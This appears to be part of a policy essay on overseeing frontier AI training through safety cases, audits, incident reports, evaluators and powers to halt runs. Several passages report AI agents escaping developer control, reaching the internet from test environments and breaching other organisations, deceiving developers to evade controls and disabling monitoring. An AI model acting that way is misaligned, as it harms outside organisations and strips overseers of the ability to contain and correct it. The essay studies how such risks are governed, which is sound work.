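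A safety case takes more work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. Covering development matters because a system can do harm before its release.

The lone developer might claim in a safety case that the next run cannot affect anything outside the rented machines. Three smaller claims would support this: the system has no route to the internet, nobody can copy it out unnoticed, and someone can switch it off within a minute. Reviewers could test each claim separately, using network settings, data logs and a practice shutdown. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 86%.

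Developers may decide that the system is safe and then collect evidence for that conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Developers should therefore have to publish the reviewers' main objections, and their own replies, alongside the safety case.

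The state laws require something looser, a general plan for managing catastrophic risk. Under SB 315 and the RAISE Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from the developer's control.

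Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares SB 315 to securities law, because companies must disclose their plans but the state doesn't decide which models are good or bad. The largest companies were already writing such plans voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) published another in May to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules. These plans help outsiders hold a company to its word, but they don't show whether its next training run is safe.

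OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases before frontier training continues would come closer, but it would bind other developers only if legislators adopted it.

### Independent evaluators

Evaluators could examine a system each time its total training compute was about to quadruple, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, and again before its first connection to the internet. A developer heading for 10²⁶ FLOP would then face four reviews during training. If each review left 3,000 rented chips idle for a week, it would cost about $1 million in rent at the prices used earlier. Evaluators could avoid this cost by studying a saved copy while training continued, but that makes sense only if the training run is well isolated.

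SB 315 requires a yearly audit, so a company could train an entire model between two audits. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own risk plan. A company with an undemanding plan could pass while training a dangerous model. Auditors must get access to all the materials they reasonably need, but the company can forbid them to take notes or remove documents. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days.

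The company chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, but an auditor who wants the job again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. This is strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor, although pollution is much easier to remeasure than an AI system's aims.

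A state could copy the Gujarat method by charging developers a fee and assigning evaluators itself. California's approach is milder. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state will set standards for "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. Developers have some reason to use it, because a court may consider an audit when hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

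Under AB 1405, auditors will have to register from 2029 and may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Extending that ban for a year or two after the audit would make it harder for a company to reward a favorable report with a job.

Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would breed distrust. A supporter compared AI auditors to the accountants who check company finances. The Chamber is right that nobody has a reliable test for hidden aims, but auditors can already check network settings, access logs and whether a company ran the tests it promised. Their reports should present these checks separately from any judgement about the system's aims.

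Outside investigations are also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, estimates that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. An investigator that depends on the company for tools is less independent than one with its own budget, and a related model may share the agents' blind spots, though this doesn't make METR's findings wrong.

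#### What the companies have promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, also includes independent evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new legal requirements.

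CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and that they will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and an easy test.

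The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed would have permanent access, so they could notice trouble between formal reviews. An embedded evaluator might have understood the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026, two months before the attack. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may start to share their assumptions, and the company could withdraw a voluntary promise. The evaluators should rotate between companies and have a legal right to report concerns directly to a public official.

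### Researcher access, incident reports and employees

None of the four state laws requires companies to give independent researchers access to a model. If a company admitted 10,000 researchers, as Kokotajlo suggested, and each used $1,000 of computing power a month, the bill would be $10 million a month before the cost of vetting and monitoring them. Access could become a formality if the company had to approve every paper before publication, or if it let researchers question the model but not examine its internal workings. A fairer contract would let the company delay a paper for a month to fix a dangerous fault, but not suppress the paper.

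Incident reports are less burdensome, and Illinois and New York require them within 72 hours. If a critical incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The laws' weakness is their narrow definition of an incident. Under both, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but these laws might have required it to report few or none of those cases.

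A better rule would also cover near misses, such as an agent that reaches the internet without permission but harms nobody. American aviation has had a confidential system for reporting near misses since 1976, and pilots who promptly report unintentional violations can often avoid a penalty. AI developers would probably report more if they had similar protection. Officials would need enough staff to read the reports, or they would miss serious warnings among hundreds of trivial ones.

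SB 315 also forbids companies to punish certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. A large developer must offer an anonymous way to raise concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed something strange while doing other work might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The lone developer has no employees, so protecting staff at the company that rents out the machines would help.

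### The power to order a halt

The Illinois and New York laws don't let officials stop a training run because it is dangerous. The states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, but the larger fine is only about 0.4% of what it probably cost to rent the computing power for Grok 4. The European Commission has stronger powers, but they mostly concern models already on the market.

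Companies have also written halt conditions into their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which developers would stop developing or deploying a model if their safeguards were insufficient. But a company can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its broader promise to pause. Under the White House Accord, a committee of the board must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The committee's members would have to slow down the company, though they are also supposed to protect its profits.

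A law could instead let a designated official pause a particular run for 14 days on specific grounds, such as an unguarded route to the internet, agents that disable monitoring, or a refusal to admit evaluators. A judge would review the order within days, and extending it would require new evidence.

This power could also become a formality if the official never used it for fear of being blamed for stopping a harmless project. One remedy is to require the official to answer each written warning from an evaluator within two days and give reasons for doing nothing. The main drawbacks would be delays to harmless projects and the expense of compensating some of them.

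### Who escapes the rules

SB 315 counts individuals as developers, but training a model at its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million at the rental prices used earlier. Of the four models compared earlier, only Grok 4 exceeds the threshold by Epoch AI's estimates. Kimi K2.5 used about 1/17 of the threshold amount. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

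The lone developer and a group of friends who pool their savings therefore fall outside the Illinois and New York laws. The company with a thousand staff might too, if it spends only tens of millions of dollars on training. If investors gave it $200 million for a larger training run before it had any revenue, it would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model on release. But it wouldn't need a risk plan or an audit, and the main fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

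Downloaded models make the boundary less clear. The threshold includes both the original training run and any changes a developer makes to an earlier model. If someone released the weights of a model above the threshold, a court might have to decide whether an individual who altered it slightly had become a frontier developer.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly states that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. But lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover the lone developer would also cover thousands of students and small businesses.

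It would be better to regulate what the system does. For example, compute providers could ask customers to register when they run agents that design and train other AI systems without human help. Many customers would answer incorrectly, by mistake or deliberately, so providers would need to check their answers against the logs.

### When testing causes the harm

The hardest objection to regulated openness is that evaluators may cause the accidents they are trying to prevent. They run dangerous systems on purpose, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and having more evaluators increases the chance that one of them makes a mistake.

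Infosecurity Magazine says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of Anthropic's cases involved misconfigured evaluations, and one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

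If each evaluation has a 0.5% chance of letting the system out, the chance of at least one escape is about 5% across ten independent evaluations and about 39% across 100. This is another reason to keep researchers on guarded machines instead of giving them copies of the system. One team could then check the network settings for everyone, but an error there would affect every test, so a second team should check them too.

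Supporters of testing can reply that an untested system will probably run anyway, with access to real tools and customers. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a breach that does 10 units of harm, so the test's expected harm is 0.1 units. Suppose also that the system has a 5% chance of a fault that would do 1,000 units of harm in ordinary use, and that the test would find that fault 40% of the time. If the developer fixes what the test finds, the test prevents 20 units of expected harm.

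This reply is convincing for systems whose accidents are recoverable, but much weaker for a system that could escape permanently. An escape during testing would then be as bad as one after release, so if evaluators can't contain the system, the only safe choice is not to run it.

For other systems, evaluators should test the containment before they test the model. They could start with a harmless program that tries every route to the internet, then run an older, weaker model, and finally the new one. Safeguards against cyberattacks should stay on unless the test is specifically about what happens without them. Evaluators should also have to report their own accidents. In Illinois and New York, developers must report accidents, while evaluators may report them as members of the public.

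### Capture, cost and flight

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator, and there is some evidence for this. New York's bill originally required outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that an amendment removed that requirement. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) still requires risk plans and incident reports. SB 813 requires California to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

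Those engineers know things that officials don't, and the groups must also include AI safety experts. Competitors have some incentive to expose one another's weaknesses, but they all benefit from rules that are easy to meet or too expensive for newcomers to follow. The state can limit the damage from self-interested advice by publishing it and leaving the final decision to people with no financial interest. Openness helps because outsiders who can read the audit reports are more likely to notice when standards slip.

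Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. A $400,000 review would add 5% to the estimated $8 million rental bill for training Kimi K2.5, but only 0.06% to the $700 million bill for Grok 4. A developer with $165,000 to spend could not afford it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. A small developer could do these first and face a full review only if the evaluations revealed a dangerous ability. Public money should pay for that review, since an expensive requirement would give small developers a strong reason to hide.

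Others warn that strict rules will drive research abroad. A company gains little by moving its office if it keeps its American customers, because the state laws, according to Crowell & Moring, cover developers anywhere whose models are available to users in those states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard. But a lone developer has no customers to lose and could rent machines in another country. Only cooperation between providers and governments in several countries would close that gap.

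The state rules face pressure from Washington too. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The complaint about inconsistency is weaker now that the three states have adopted similar laws. SB 315 lets developers follow federal rules instead if those rules are at least roughly as strict, so one national law could replace the state requirements without lowering the standard.

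### Comparing secrecy, publication and regulated openness

| | Secrecy | Unrestricted publication | Regulated openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Mostly those the developer's own staff notice | Potentially many, but nobody has a duty to look | Many errors of known kinds, though hidden aims may go unnoticed |
| Misuse | Low, unless someone steals or leaks the system | High if the system is dangerous, because nobody can recall the copies | Fairly low, though reviewers may leak details |
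| Racing | Rivals may race because of rumours | Followers catch up quickly, so leaders have less time for safety | Reviewers can correct rumours, but late results may still cause a sprint |
| Concentration of power | High | Low, though owners of the most chips keep an advantage | Moderate, since regulators and large companies have much of the power |
| Ease of a justified halt | Low, because there is little evidence | Low, because others can continue | High, if an official can act on the evidence |

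Regulated openness is the best of the three approaches for a system that might be dangerous, mainly because it gives officials evidence while a halt can still work. It spreads power less than unrestricted publication does and is more prone to leaks than well-kept secrecy. Most small models are not dangerous enough to justify the extra burden, so their developers should remain free to publish.

The advantage disappears if the steps become formalities. An audit that never finds anything could be worse than secrecy, because customers and officials would trust a system that nobody had properly checked.

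### How it would work in the invented case

No current American rule in the table would require the lone developer to register or admit evaluators. Under the procedure described here, the compute provider would ask the developer to register when they rented machines to automate AI research. In the first week, the developer would submit a short safety case for the next run. Evaluators would check the network settings in the second week and the claimed abilities in the third and fourth, at public expense.

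If the developer refused to let the evaluators in, the official could hold the risky run for 14 days and ask the provider to preserve the data. The refusal would break a known rule, so nobody would have to prove that a catastrophe was coming. The developer could end the hold by accepting the inspection. If the evaluators found an open route to the internet, the run would resume once the developer had closed it.

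The company with a thousand staff could pay for its own review, but a public body should choose the evaluators. The evaluators would need to stay throughout training, because the company may own its machines, in which case no outside provider would be watching. Employees who disagreed with the safety case could tell the evaluators directly.

A developer who publishes everything has already done most of what registration and disclosure require. Evaluators would concentrate on testing the next set of weights before release, and would report any faults that also affect earlier versions.
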